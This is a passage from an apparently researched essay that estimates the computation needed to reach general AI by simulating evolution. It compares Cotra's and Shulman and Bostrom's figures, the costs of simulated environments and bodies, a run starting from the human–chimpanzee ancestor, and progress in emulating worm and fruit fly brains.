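| Neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 | 3 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^40 |
| Cotra's assumption for a worm | 33 | 10^43 | 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^42 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200,000 | 4 × 10^47 | 4 × 10^45 |
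| Hodgkin–Huxley with compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^48 to 4 × 10^49 |

With the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times Cotra's. They assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and three times as many seconds. With the coarsest model, their total is within a factor of three of hers. The two estimates therefore agree more closely than the published figures do, but only with this model, which uses the least computation per neuron.

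Each estimate also omits animals that the other includes. Shulman and Bostrom leave out nematodes, which makes little difference because all nematodes together have only about 3% as many neurons as the animals in their estimate. Cotra leaves out insects. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, insects would perform three times as much computation as nematodes if every insect had a fruit fly's brain, but only a tenth as much if a typical insect has about 3,000 neurons.

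Counting by neuron also assumes that every neuron takes the same amount of computation to simulate. Cotra's figure for the human brain implies 10^4 FLOP/s or more per neuron, about 300 times the figure for a worm's neuron. Most of the difference comes from synapses, since a worm's neuron has about 25 and a human neuron has thousands. But these choices change the result by only one or two orders of magnitude, compared with ten orders of magnitude for the level of detail in the neuron model.

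### The cost of a world for worms

Both totals cover only neurons, not the world that stimulates them. Sempere accepted the worm count but objected to this omission. He quotes Alexey Guzey, who granted that counting only the firing of neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation. But Guzey said that nobody knows in advance how to make neurons fire correctly without simulating what the animal senses.

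Misha Yagudin told Sempere that it was unclear whether Cotra's estimate was about simulating evolution. If 10^41 FLOP is a rough size for some future training run, it doesn't depend on simulating worms or their environment. But Sempere cared about the number because he believed that a literal rerun of evolution would very likely produce something as intelligent as people. There is much less reason to believe this of a run that leaves out most of what was available to evolution.

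Ahuja and Schmidt used two examples to estimate the computation needed to simulate an environment for a billion years. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for that long would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Running the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that has modeled the whole atmosphere, would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both amounts are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP. The second is too high for the weather alone, because the machine simulated a day of weather in only 1,518 seconds. The atmosphere model took about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, roughly the same as Minecraft.

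These figures are reassuring only if a worm can live in such a world. The atmosphere model divides the globe into squares about ten kilometres across. If 10^21 worms were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, there would be two million per square metre, and 200 trillion would share each square. A Minecraft computer simulates the neighbourhood of one player. Simulating a separate neighbourhood for every worm would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP for the whole run, which is 50 million times the estimate for brains. The computation needed for surroundings therefore ranges over 21 orders of magnitude, depending mainly on how many animals can share one simulated place.

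The defender of Cotra's estimate in the forum discussion of Sempere's post approached the problem from the other end, by asking how far a modest budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would go. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, so the budget allows:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 m² ≈ 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre

That is about 10^12 FLOP/s for each ten-metre square. The defender's comparison with a high-end graphics card holds for double-precision arithmetic, but such cards are dozens of times faster in the single precision that games use. Still, 10^12 FLOP/s seems enough for quite detailed physics in a plot of that size, at least if it contains only a few large animals.

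But the plot also contains 200 million worms, and each one's share, about 4,000 FLOP/s, is less than the 10^4 for its brain. Simulating even a crude body would take more than that share. *C. elegans* moves with 95 muscle cells along its body. Updating each of them 100 times per second, at ten operations per update, takes about 10^5 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the brain, and this leaves out the gut, the skin and anything for the worm to push against. A factor of ten counts as a mistake in the estimate on the scale that Yagudin proposed to Sempere.

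The defender considered giving each worm a weak graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s, which would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP, but thought worms mattered too little to justify this. The defender preferred to divide the budget among about ten billion human-sized creatures, giving each 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for a nearly photorealistic world. But the 10^25 FLOP/s in that budget comes from the worms' brains. If worms don't matter, a designer could leave out their brains too, and the total for brains would fall. If they do matter, the simulation also needs an environment for them, so Cotra's figure can't be right in both cases.

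The defender also suggested a smaller planet with more habitable land, and a program that computes fine detail only where there are animals. Sempere doubted that the world divides up so neatly, because animals, water and falling objects cross from one square into the next, so neighbouring machines must keep exchanging information. He wondered whether closed rooms would avoid this, but animals in them could not migrate, and a new variant could not spread. A program that computes detail only where it matters must also store what it left out, or an animal that returns to its burrow may find a different one. At two million worms per square metre, hardly any part of the surface would be empty anyway. Sempere added that interactions among many animals make the work harder to divide among machines, which would make the run longer.

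The split of computation between brains and surroundings could also change over time. Cotra assumes in her forecasts that better algorithms will steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives her rate as a halving every two to three years. That rate comes from machine learning, and one forum participant objected that it may not carry over to simulated surroundings. If brains and surroundings took equal amounts of computation today, and only the computation for brains halved every two and a half years, the surroundings would take about a thousand times as much as the brains after 25 years. The defender thought that progress on surroundings could plausibly be slower but could also be faster, and later allowed that surroundings might add six orders of magnitude to the estimate.

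Designers could try to avoid simulating the surroundings by giving the evolving brains robot bodies in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom rejected this idea because the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild. They would also evolve in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

### Computation outside neurons

Another participant in the discussion thought it was a mistake to split life into neurons and environment. Simple organisms solve difficult problems with cells that aren't neurons. An immune system, for example, has to recognise parasites it has never encountered. An estimate that counts only neurons as computing puts all of this in the "environment", which then includes much more than rocks and weather.

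*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* bases its case for simulating molecules on a more general version of this argument. When a child learns, neural activity changes the child's brain, so it makes sense to measure learning by neural computation. Evolution changes DNA, and neurons, like the heart and the gut, influence those changes only by affecting survival and reproduction. Counting neural operations therefore does not measure how much work evolution did.

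That conclusion seems correct, but it doesn't follow that a simulation must include every heart cell. For selection to work, the right animals have to reproduce. If a crude model of the heart leads to the same survivors as a detailed one, the extra detail wastes computation. Simulating a brain's whole lifetime is also wasteful if a good test can replace it, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. They also doubt that the environments most like nature would be the best for evolving intelligence.

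The computation needed therefore depends heavily on how crudely the bodies can be simulated, which nobody knows. *C. elegans* has about a thousand cells. If each took only as much computation as the simulated minimal bacterium, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the worms' bodies would need 2 × 10^55 FLOP over the whole run. That is 14 orders of magnitude more than their brains would need, and an animal cell is larger and more complicated than that bacterium. Leaving things out of the simulation could also have side effects. Many biologists think that parasites are one reason why animals reproduce sexually, which mixes genes and can speed up selection. In a simulation without disease, the designers would have to impose sex as a rule.

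Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, avoided the division between neurons and everything else by starting from energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at a temperature of 3 kelvin, near absolute zero. Dividing the energy by the limit gives about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this for several reasons:

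- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems work four or five orders of magnitude above the limit.
- Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes another two or three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two more.

He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation and got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

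Erdil's figure of 10^45 may limit how much computation organisms have done, but a computer could need more than that to simulate them along with their bodies and surroundings. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself. In an extreme example, simulating one division of the minimal cell took 300 GPU-hours, while the living cell needs only a trace of sugar to divide.

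### Cotra's case that brains dominate

Cotra expected an environment to take substantially less computation than the agent inside it. For a model that works only with text, images or video, the environment takes almost no computation. She also thought that some abstract mathematical worlds might take little computation and still be rich enough to support great intelligence. For simulated worlds, she relied on the fact that game-playing programs and their games took roughly equal amounts of computation. The programs were still far from perfect players, so a larger one could learn more from the same game. If a world needs other intelligent creatures, they can be copies of the model in training. She was less sure about worlds with complex physics or many other creatures, but still thought it likely that the model would take most of the computation.

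Cotra's argument works well for large brains. A human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 2,000 times as much computation as Minecraft, while a worm's brain at 10^4 takes a 50-millionth as much. A brain would match Minecraft at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is roughly half a mouse's brain, since Cotra uses 10^11 for a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. If every animal in a run had a brain at least that large, it would be reasonable to ignore the computation for a Minecraft-like world. But her total comes almost entirely from worms. The point about copies helps somewhat, since an animal's rivals and predators are part of its surroundings and the total already includes their brains. It does not include their bodies, or plants and microbes.

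One participant in the forum discussion suggested that 10^41 FLOP might look more like an AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Simulating the environment would then take little computation. But this approach would lose the main advantage of starting from the first neurons, which is that Earth's environment, unlike any simple game, has already produced general intelligence.

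Someone would also have to build the environment before running the simulation. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said she had focused mostly on when computation would be affordable, and that a lack of suitable data and environments might cause delays even after that.

### What the initial state would contain

The first nervous system would be the easiest part to specify. A net of 50 cells has 2,450 possible one-way connections, and a single line of code can set them all if they are random.

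The genome would be much harder. It has to describe those 50 cells and, hundreds of millions of simulated years later, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The human genome does this with about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, or less than one byte per 100,000 synapses. That is too little to list the connections, so the genome must contain rules for growing them. A larger brain does not seem to need a larger genome either, since a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. Another of Cotra's hypotheses is based on the idea that evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. She doubts that researchers could soon do the same. They would have to work out how the genome produces a brain or invent a method that works as well, and even then, current training methods might not be able to search the resulting space. This strengthens Baum's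 objection, because the designers of a run that starts with neurons would face the same problem at the start.

The designers would also have to decide what a neuron can do. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that these models may still be wrong in subtle ways that matter. Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, lists other differences between brains and the artificial networks of 2020. Brains have a more complicated layout, with signals running both forwards and back. Their moment-to-moment activity also seems to follow more complicated rules, and their structure can change during an animal's life. Lin concluded that evolution searched a larger space of designs than anyone knows how to specify. If the designers leave out something essential, running the simulation for longer will not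 make it succeed.

Bodies need the same openness. Evolution must be able to turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye, or a fin into a hand, through small changes that each help the animal. The physical world must also include light that forms images, air that carries sound and rock that breaks to an edge, because some of the worms' descendants will need images, speech and sharp stones even though the worms do not. The designers could add these features during the run, but they would then also have to get right what to add and when.

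The first animals also needed food, much of it microbes. Microbes have no neurons, so they add nothing to the 10^41 FLOP, but the designers would have to supply them or a substitute that grows back and is not too easy to find. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating the surroundings in as much detail as the keenest senses among our ancestors could perceive. They noted that this would overlook species such as microbes, which never became intelligent but strongly influenced the species that did.

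A random net of cells might also lack whatever hidden advantage the worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses had. Crows and elephants descend from the same animal and also became fairly intelligent. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves easily from such an animal, and the second is that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is very hard. The third is that the ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend, and that worms on other planets without this advantage left no descendants able to ask about their origins. If the third explanation is right, a randomly connected net is a bad starting point, and the designers would need to copy an animal whose genome no longer exists.

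Starting from that worm would hardly reduce the computation. It lived at least 560 million years ago, so a run that begins with it is at most 7% shorter than one that begins 600 million years ago with a simple nerve net. Cotra's estimate assumes a constant 10^25 FLOP/s, so the total falls only in proportion to the simulated time. To reduce the total tenfold, a run would have to begin about 60 million years ago, and its designers would have to specify a world that already contained mammals, birds, insects and flowering plants.

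## Starting from the ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a population of apes that lived in Africa roughly seven million years ago. A simulation that began with these apes would start with animals that already had large brains, grasping hands, long childhoods and social groups. Evolution would only have to produce the differences between these apes and humans, so the run would need far less computation than one that starts with worms. But the designers would have to specify a working ape and the world it lived in.

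### How much computation the run would need

Nobody seems to have published a total for such a run, so the rough calculation below multiplies separately published figures for time, population and brains.

Geneticists date the split between two species from the differences in their DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the human–chimpanzee split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 7 million. The date depends partly on how old chimpanzees are when they have offspring. According to *Generation Length*, some estimates used an age with no apparent basis in observation. Researchers who measured it with genetic parentage tests got 24.6 years, which moved the split back to 7 or 8 million years ago and agreed better with the fossils. Seven million years is about 2 × 10^14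 seconds, or 285,000 chimpanzee generations.

Yoo and colleagues also estimate that the ancestral population had an effective size of 198,000. Effective size is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random genetic change, and real populations are usually larger. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of fewer than 10^7 people before agriculture is a reasonable upper limit. The run would therefore need between 10^5 and 10^7 individuals.

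For the brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and thought it less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10^21. With his central figure, the total is:

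2 × 10^14 seconds × 10^5 to 10^7 apes × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^34 to 2 × 10^36 FLOP

This total is 50,000 to 5 million times less than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for all animal brains since the first neurons. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain widens the total to between 2 × 10^32 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

An ape's brain is about a third the size of a person's, so 10^15 FLOP/s is probably too high for the early part of the run. It could also be too low throughout, because Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough with the right software, while this run would have to simulate whatever brains the genomes produced. Simulating 10^11 neurons with the electrically realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 10^17 FLOP/s.

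These totals also assume that the first run succeeds. A late start would not avoid the hard step that, on one of Shulman's explanations, separates chimpanzees from people. Chimpanzees are some evidence for such a step, since they descend from the same apes as people and have had the same seven million years without evolving human intelligence. If one run in a thousand succeeded, the expected total would rise to between 2 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^39 FLOP.

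### Where the saving comes from

The shorter period accounts for only a small part of the reduction in computation. Starting 7 million years ago instead of 600 million divides the simulated time by about 90, but simulating every animal brain on Earth over that period would still take 2 × 10^39 FLOP. The rest of the reduction comes from simulating the brains of only one lineage.

| Brains in the simulation | Period | FLOP/s for brains | Total FLOP |
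| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All animals | 600 million years | 10^25 | 2 × 10^41 |
| All animals | 7 million years | 10^25 | 2 × 10^39 |
| 10^7 apes | 7 million years | 10^22 | 2 × 10^36 |
| 10^5 apes | 7 million years | 10^20 | 2 × 10^34 |

(The first total is twice Cotra's because she rounded the time down.)

The apes would still need other animals around them. A chimpanzee may have about a square kilometre of forest. At two million worms per square metre, that area holds 2 × 10^12 worms, whose brains would take 20 times as much computation as the chimpanzee's, not counting their bodies. A designer would have enough computation to simulate the brains of some larger animals. On Cotra's figures, a mouse's brain takes about 10^12 FLOP/s, so adding a thousand mice per ape would double the total. Most other life would have to be scripted, with simple rules for the number and behaviour of each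 organism instead of simulated brains and evolution.

Simulating the physical surroundings is less of a problem for apes than it was for worms. A Minecraft-like world for each ape would add only 0.05% to the computation for its brain, and even the nearly photorealistic world that Cotra's defender suggested would add 40%.

Starting from this ancestor appears to require much less computation than starting earlier in evolution. But someone would have to create the simulated ape and write scripts for everything around it, from leopards and fig trees to gut bacteria.

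### The genome

The genome is one of the smallest parts of the initial state. The chimpanzee genome that Yoo and colleagues assembled has 3.14 billion letters, or 785 megabytes at two bits per letter. In principle, a computer could write a 700-megabyte genome with about 6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), at 10^-21 joules per bit. Evolution probably used many exajoules (10^18 joules each) to find it. That may be an understatement, because living things use about 4,000 exajoules every year if they capture a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth takes in.

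A late start would save computation because evolution has already done the earlier search, but designers can only copy a genome they have. The ancestor is extinct, and DNA does not survive for seven million years in a warm climate, so researchers have to infer its genome from living apes. Where humans and chimpanzees have different DNA letters, researchers can compare both with the gorilla. If the gorilla matches the chimpanzee, the ancestor probably had that letter too, and the change happened in the human lineage.

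This method works for much of the genome, but Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with the other species' genomes or did not match them one to one. Much of this is repetitive DNA that may not matter much, but some of it is rich in genes. Several genes that only humans have, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, arose when older genes were duplicated, and biologists associate them with the evolution of the frontal cortex. A simulation would therefore have to include mutations that copy stretches of DNA and model how the extra copies affect a growing brain.

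The ancestor was also a population whose members had different genomes. Yoo and colleagues inferred that, for an average of 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes, the family tree of the DNA differs from that of the species. This happens when an ancestral population carries several versions of a sequence and its descendants inherit them in a pattern that doesn't match the order in which the species split. The designers would need a whole population with realistic variation, because selection can only act on differences. Some of the versions that mattered may have disappeared from all living apes.

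The picojoules also cover only the genome, which does nothing without a cell to read it.

### Growing an ape

A fertilised egg contains proteins that switch genes on and off, machinery for making more proteins, and mitochondria, which supply energy and have some DNA of their own. All of these have to be compatible with the genome. When biologists put the nucleus of one mammal's cell into an egg from a distantly related species, the embryo usually stops developing early. An ape embryo also needs a womb to provide oxygen, nutrients and hormones for about eight months.

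Modelling this ancestor from the chemistry up would require far more knowledge than modelling the bacterium Syn3A, which has only 493 genes. Yoo and colleagues count between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes in the apes they sequenced. Computation would also be a problem, because a human body has about 3 × 10^13 cells. If each cell took as much computation as Syn3A, simulating the bodies of 10^5 apes for seven million years would take about 10^48 FLOP, far more than the estimate for all animal brains.

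The designers would therefore need a shortcut that predicts the animal from its genome. In people, this kind of prediction has been studied most for height. Geneticists have compared the DNA of more than five million people and found about 12,000 places in the genome where common differences affect height. These differences explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries. Machine learning has improved predictions of DNA's molecular effects. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts molecular measurements, such as how active a gene will be in a particular type of cell, but it does not predict a body or a brain.

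These methods are useful in medicine, but they fall far short of what the run requires. The height predictions compare people who already share nearly all their genes and development, so we cannot use them to simulate how a skeleton grows. A simulation would also have to handle mutations that no living animal has. If each of 10^5 apes per generation carries about 60 new mutations, as human babies do, the model has to predict the effects of nearly 2 × 10^12 mutations over the whole run. A small bias in these predictions could ruin the run. If the model slightly overestimates the harm of mutations that enlarge the brain, selection will remove them in every generation, and more computation will not help.

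Brain development also depends on what the young animal experiences. If one of a kitten's eyes stays closed during its first few months, the kitten remains nearly blind in that eye, even though the eye is healthy, because its brain's connections have developed around the other eye. Designers therefore could not perfect their rules for growing a brain before simulating the world around it. If the simulated light or the mother's behaviour were wrong, correct rules could still produce a defective brain.

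### What the first generation already knows

Apes learn a lot from other apes. Young chimpanzees in some communities take years to learn to crack nuts with stones. Monkeys that researchers raised in isolation often neglected or attacked their own first infants. So a population of newborn apes with perfect genomes would die, and a population of adults with blank memories might not raise the next generation.

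To start with competent adults, the designers would have to specify what the adults' brains had learned. If an ape has 10^14 synapses and each needs a byte, the state of one adult brain is 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times the size of the genome. For 10^5 apes, the total is 10^19 bytes. Carlsmith warns that memory, and the speed at which a computer can move data, may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. But storing the data is again easier than knowing what it should be, because nobody has a record of what an ape knew seven million years ago. Chimpanzees are an uncertain guide because their communities differ in the tools they use.

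Designers might avoid this by giving the first infants scripted mothers and letting the population develop its own customs. The apes would then correct some mistakes themselves, since apes that can learn will find ways to get food. But many researchers think early humans probably became more intelligent because of how their ancestors lived together. If so, the wrong social habits could make the simulated apes evolve differently.

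### Food, predators and parasites

Ecologists have tried to simulate whole communities of organisms, and their models are the best evidence of how much of the living world designers could set up. Harfoot, Newbold and colleagues (2014) presented the Madingley model, which covers land and sea, in *Emergent Global Patterns of Ecosystem Structure and Function*. Biologists have not described most species on Earth, so the model leaves species out and divides animals into 19 groups by traits such as diet and whether they are warm-blooded. It treats animals that share a group, location and body mass as one unit, called a cohort. In each simulated month the cohorts eat, grow, breed, move and die.

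Harfoot and colleagues started their model with about 1,000 cohorts in each square of the map and drew their body masses at random from a permitted range. They ran the model ten times at each of four sites, with each run lasting 1,000 simulated years. Every run settled into a stable pattern within 100 years, and plant-eaters, meat-eaters and omnivores all survived. This suggests that designers would not need to know exactly how many animals of each size lived around the ancestral apes, because errors in the starting numbers would fade.

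Something similar seems to be true of at least one parasite. The malaria model described in *Simulation Initialization*, from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) manual, starts by default with 10% of people infected. The effect of this choice essentially disappears within 6 to 24 months, taking longer in colder places.

Errors in the rules are different because the simulation repeats them at every step. In Madingley's land ecosystems, plant-eaters weighed 0.98% as much as the plants, close to the measured 0.93%. But the mass of large plant-eaters was four to six times a field estimate from Uganda, and at two coastal sites the ratio of plant-eaters to plants was a thousand times too high. On land, the model did best in savannah. In tropical forest and several other habitats, it generally had too many animals for the amount of plants, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

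The bigger problem for simulating apes is how much the model leaves out. It has no microbes on land, no animals that feed on dead matter and no fresh water. Its only land plants are evergreen and deciduous, and it assumes that the animals in each square are evenly mixed. An ape in this world could not remember which fig tree was about to ripen, or climb out of a leopard's reach. Finding scattered fruit may have helped favour large brains in primates, so a world with only generic leaves might remove a reason for apes to become intelligent. Harfoot and colleagues list intelligent behaviour among the things they still have to add.

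The details of food and predators matter because greater intelligence has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a more capable brain can need more energy and take longer to mature, and that animals that die young have less time to benefit from learning. If the scripted leopards are a little too dangerous, selection may favour apes that breed early over apes that learn. If food is too scarce, the benefits of a larger brain may not justify the energy it uses. If life is too easy, intelligence may bring little advantage. The designers would have to choose levels of food and danger that favour intelligence without knowing what those levels are.

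The designers would also have to keep adjusting the script, because real leopards and parasites evolve, while scripted ones would otherwise stay the same for 285,000 generations. The designers could probably leave out most parasites, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. But some evolutionary races may have rewarded intelligence, and designers who script all other species have to decide in advance which races to keep.

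Newer ecosystem models fill some of Madingley's gaps. Krause, Anthoni and colleagues (2025) connected Madingley to a more detailed vegetation model in *Modelling herbivory impacts on vegetation structure and productivity*. In *EcologicalNetworksDynamics.jl*, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers often model only which species eat which, and wrote software that includes other interactions. Ewers, Cook and colleagues are using data from a Malaysian rainforest to build the Virtual Ecosystem, described in *New insights to be gained from a Virtual Ecosystem*, which adds soil microbes and the cycling of water, carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. They plan to predict about 100 variables and include about 100 processes, with more than 300 links between them.

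Even so, the Virtual Ecosystem is meant for areas of up to 40,000 hectares over years to decades. It still uses groups instead of species, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of groups. Madingley's 1,000-year runs are longer, but they cover only about 40 generations of apes.

Ecosystem models can also include inheritance. OSMOSE, a model of fish communities, draws a genotype for each school of fish at random from a pool of gene variants, according to *Initialization*, part of its manual. If the adults die out during the seeding period, the program starts adding fish again. This works because the modellers have already decided what the variants do. Adding more apes to a simulated forest would not help if the simulated apes were themselves faulty.

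In the preprint *Foundational AI could usher in a new era*, Millard, Pili and colleagues (2026) argue that large models trained on data could transform the simulation of whole ecosystems. Such a model might supply better scripts than hand-written rules do. But it would learn from today's ecosystems, and in this simulation it would have to predict how extinct species responded to apes that were becoming more intelligent.

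Climate is easier because designers could read in temperature and rainfall, as Madingley does, using a reconstruction based on lake and ocean sediments. The simulation would not have to calculate the climate, since early apes had no noticeable effect on it. Errors in the reconstruction could still matter, because rainfall determines which plants grow and therefore what the apes eat.

### The proposal to evolve a successor

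The most direct proposal for simulating human evolution is the 2022 essay *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, whose author was mainly interested in values. Nobody knows how to specify human values and put them into an AI, but human evolution produced creatures that have them. The essay therefore suggests finding the features of our evolution that most shaped our values, such as pair-bonding or the ability to work out what others are thinking, and building a training process that includes them. The result would be a "successor species" with values partly like ours. The author thinks fewer than 100 such features might preserve half of what people care about, but gives the whole plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

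The essay does not choose a starting point. One commenter suggested that a rerun from chimpanzees might well produce creatures with values fairly similar to ours, whereas a run from the first RNA (a molecule related to DNA that may have carried the earliest genes) would have a hard time getting close. This is a reason to start late, apart from computation. Chimpanzees already share much of our emotional and social life, so less could go wrong. The same commenter thought the run would still have to match reality closely.

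The essay also argues that a simulation could avoid several of nature's inefficiencies, and the ape estimate can be used to work out roughly how much computation each would save. Human children take about 20 years to grow up, and designers might shorten this by copying memories into newborns. If generations took 5 years instead of 25, the computation would fall by a factor of five. But a newborn with a slightly different brain might not be able to use its parent's memories, and a long childhood may be part of how human intelligence works. The essay also mentions that people's bodies are about 50 times as heavy as their brains. The estimate above already includes this saving because it leaves out computation for bodies.

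Another inefficiency on the essay's list is that isolated populations need more than 500 members to avoid harmful inbreeding. Even a population of 500 would bring the total down to about 10^32 FLOP. But small populations tend to lose small improvements. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a mutation's advantage is smaller than one divided by twice the effective population size. For 500 apes that threshold is 0.1%, and for 198,000 it is about 0.00025%. If human intelligence came from many tiny improvements, the smaller population would lose most of them unless the designers made selection much stronger.

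More speculatively, the essay suggests replacing evolution with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters slightly to reduce its errors. The commenter objected that if the designers combined these shortcuts, replacing evolution with gradient descent, DNA with something simpler, learning with copied memories and the ancestral environment with a video game, they would "basically" be training a neural net and hoping for the best.

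The commenter also thought it would be easier to start with the human genome and simulate its growth into a person. This seems to me the most serious difficulty with starting from an ape. Biologists have the complete human genome but can only partly reconstruct the ancestor's. A designer who could simulate an ape's growth from its genome could probably simulate a person's in almost the same way, and would not need evolution. Simulating a human brain for 20 years at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a village of 100 people would take 6 × 10^25. Even the smaller of the two ape populations would take more than 10^8 times as much computation as the village.

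## Starting from a mapped brain

Designers could skip simulating evolution and growth by copying an existing adult brain. In whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a brain after death, record its structure under a microscope, and run a working model of it on a computer. A successful copy of a human brain would have general intelligence as soon as it started. T in the formula would fall from millions of years to however long the designers wanted the brain to run, and nearly all the difficulty would lie in the initial state.

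*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) laid out a plan for doing this, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then. Both distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense, and it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

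An emulation needs a connectome, which is a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

### The worm

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986 after 15 years of work. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. The map combined parts of several worms and was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) reports a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Researchers who had tried to fill it had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were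 typical of the rest. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms.

Even so, no simulation reproduces everything a worm does, because the connectome leaves out much of what determines the worm's behaviour. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since an ordinary computer can run a model this small.

The worm's wiring map shows where two neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects the other. It also leaves out signals that travel outside the synapses. In 2023, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and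 colleagues, no simulation includes them.

The properties of the cells are also mostly unknown. Many worm neurons respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of all-or-nothing spikes, and these changes depend on the ion channels in each cell. Researchers have measured only a few of those channels directly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to estimate many of the values from other species. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much that matters.

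The most complete model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its makers checked their cell models against recordings from five neurons. They adjusted the connection strengths, which they had not measured, until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms.

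Other researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. These networks could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still lists the lack of complete biological data among the main barriers to simulating nervous systems.

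### The fruit fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, presented the first map of a whole adult fly brain. The current version has 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections, not counting the weakest, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 working years correcting its tracing. Tracing them all by hand would have taken almost 800 working years, at the 11 hours per neuron that an earlier project needed.

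Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simulation of the fly's brain, also published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses determines the strength of each connection, and the type of neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The researchers had to fit only one number, which scales the strength of all the connections. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons were strongly stimulated, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

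They tested the model mainly on the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, comparing its predictions with recordings from real flies and with the effects of silencing neurons or switching them on with light. The predictions were correct in 91% of 164 tests. This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring explains a lot in these two circuits. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the figure as 95% and described it as accuracy in predicting a simulated fly's movements, but the 2024 model had no body.

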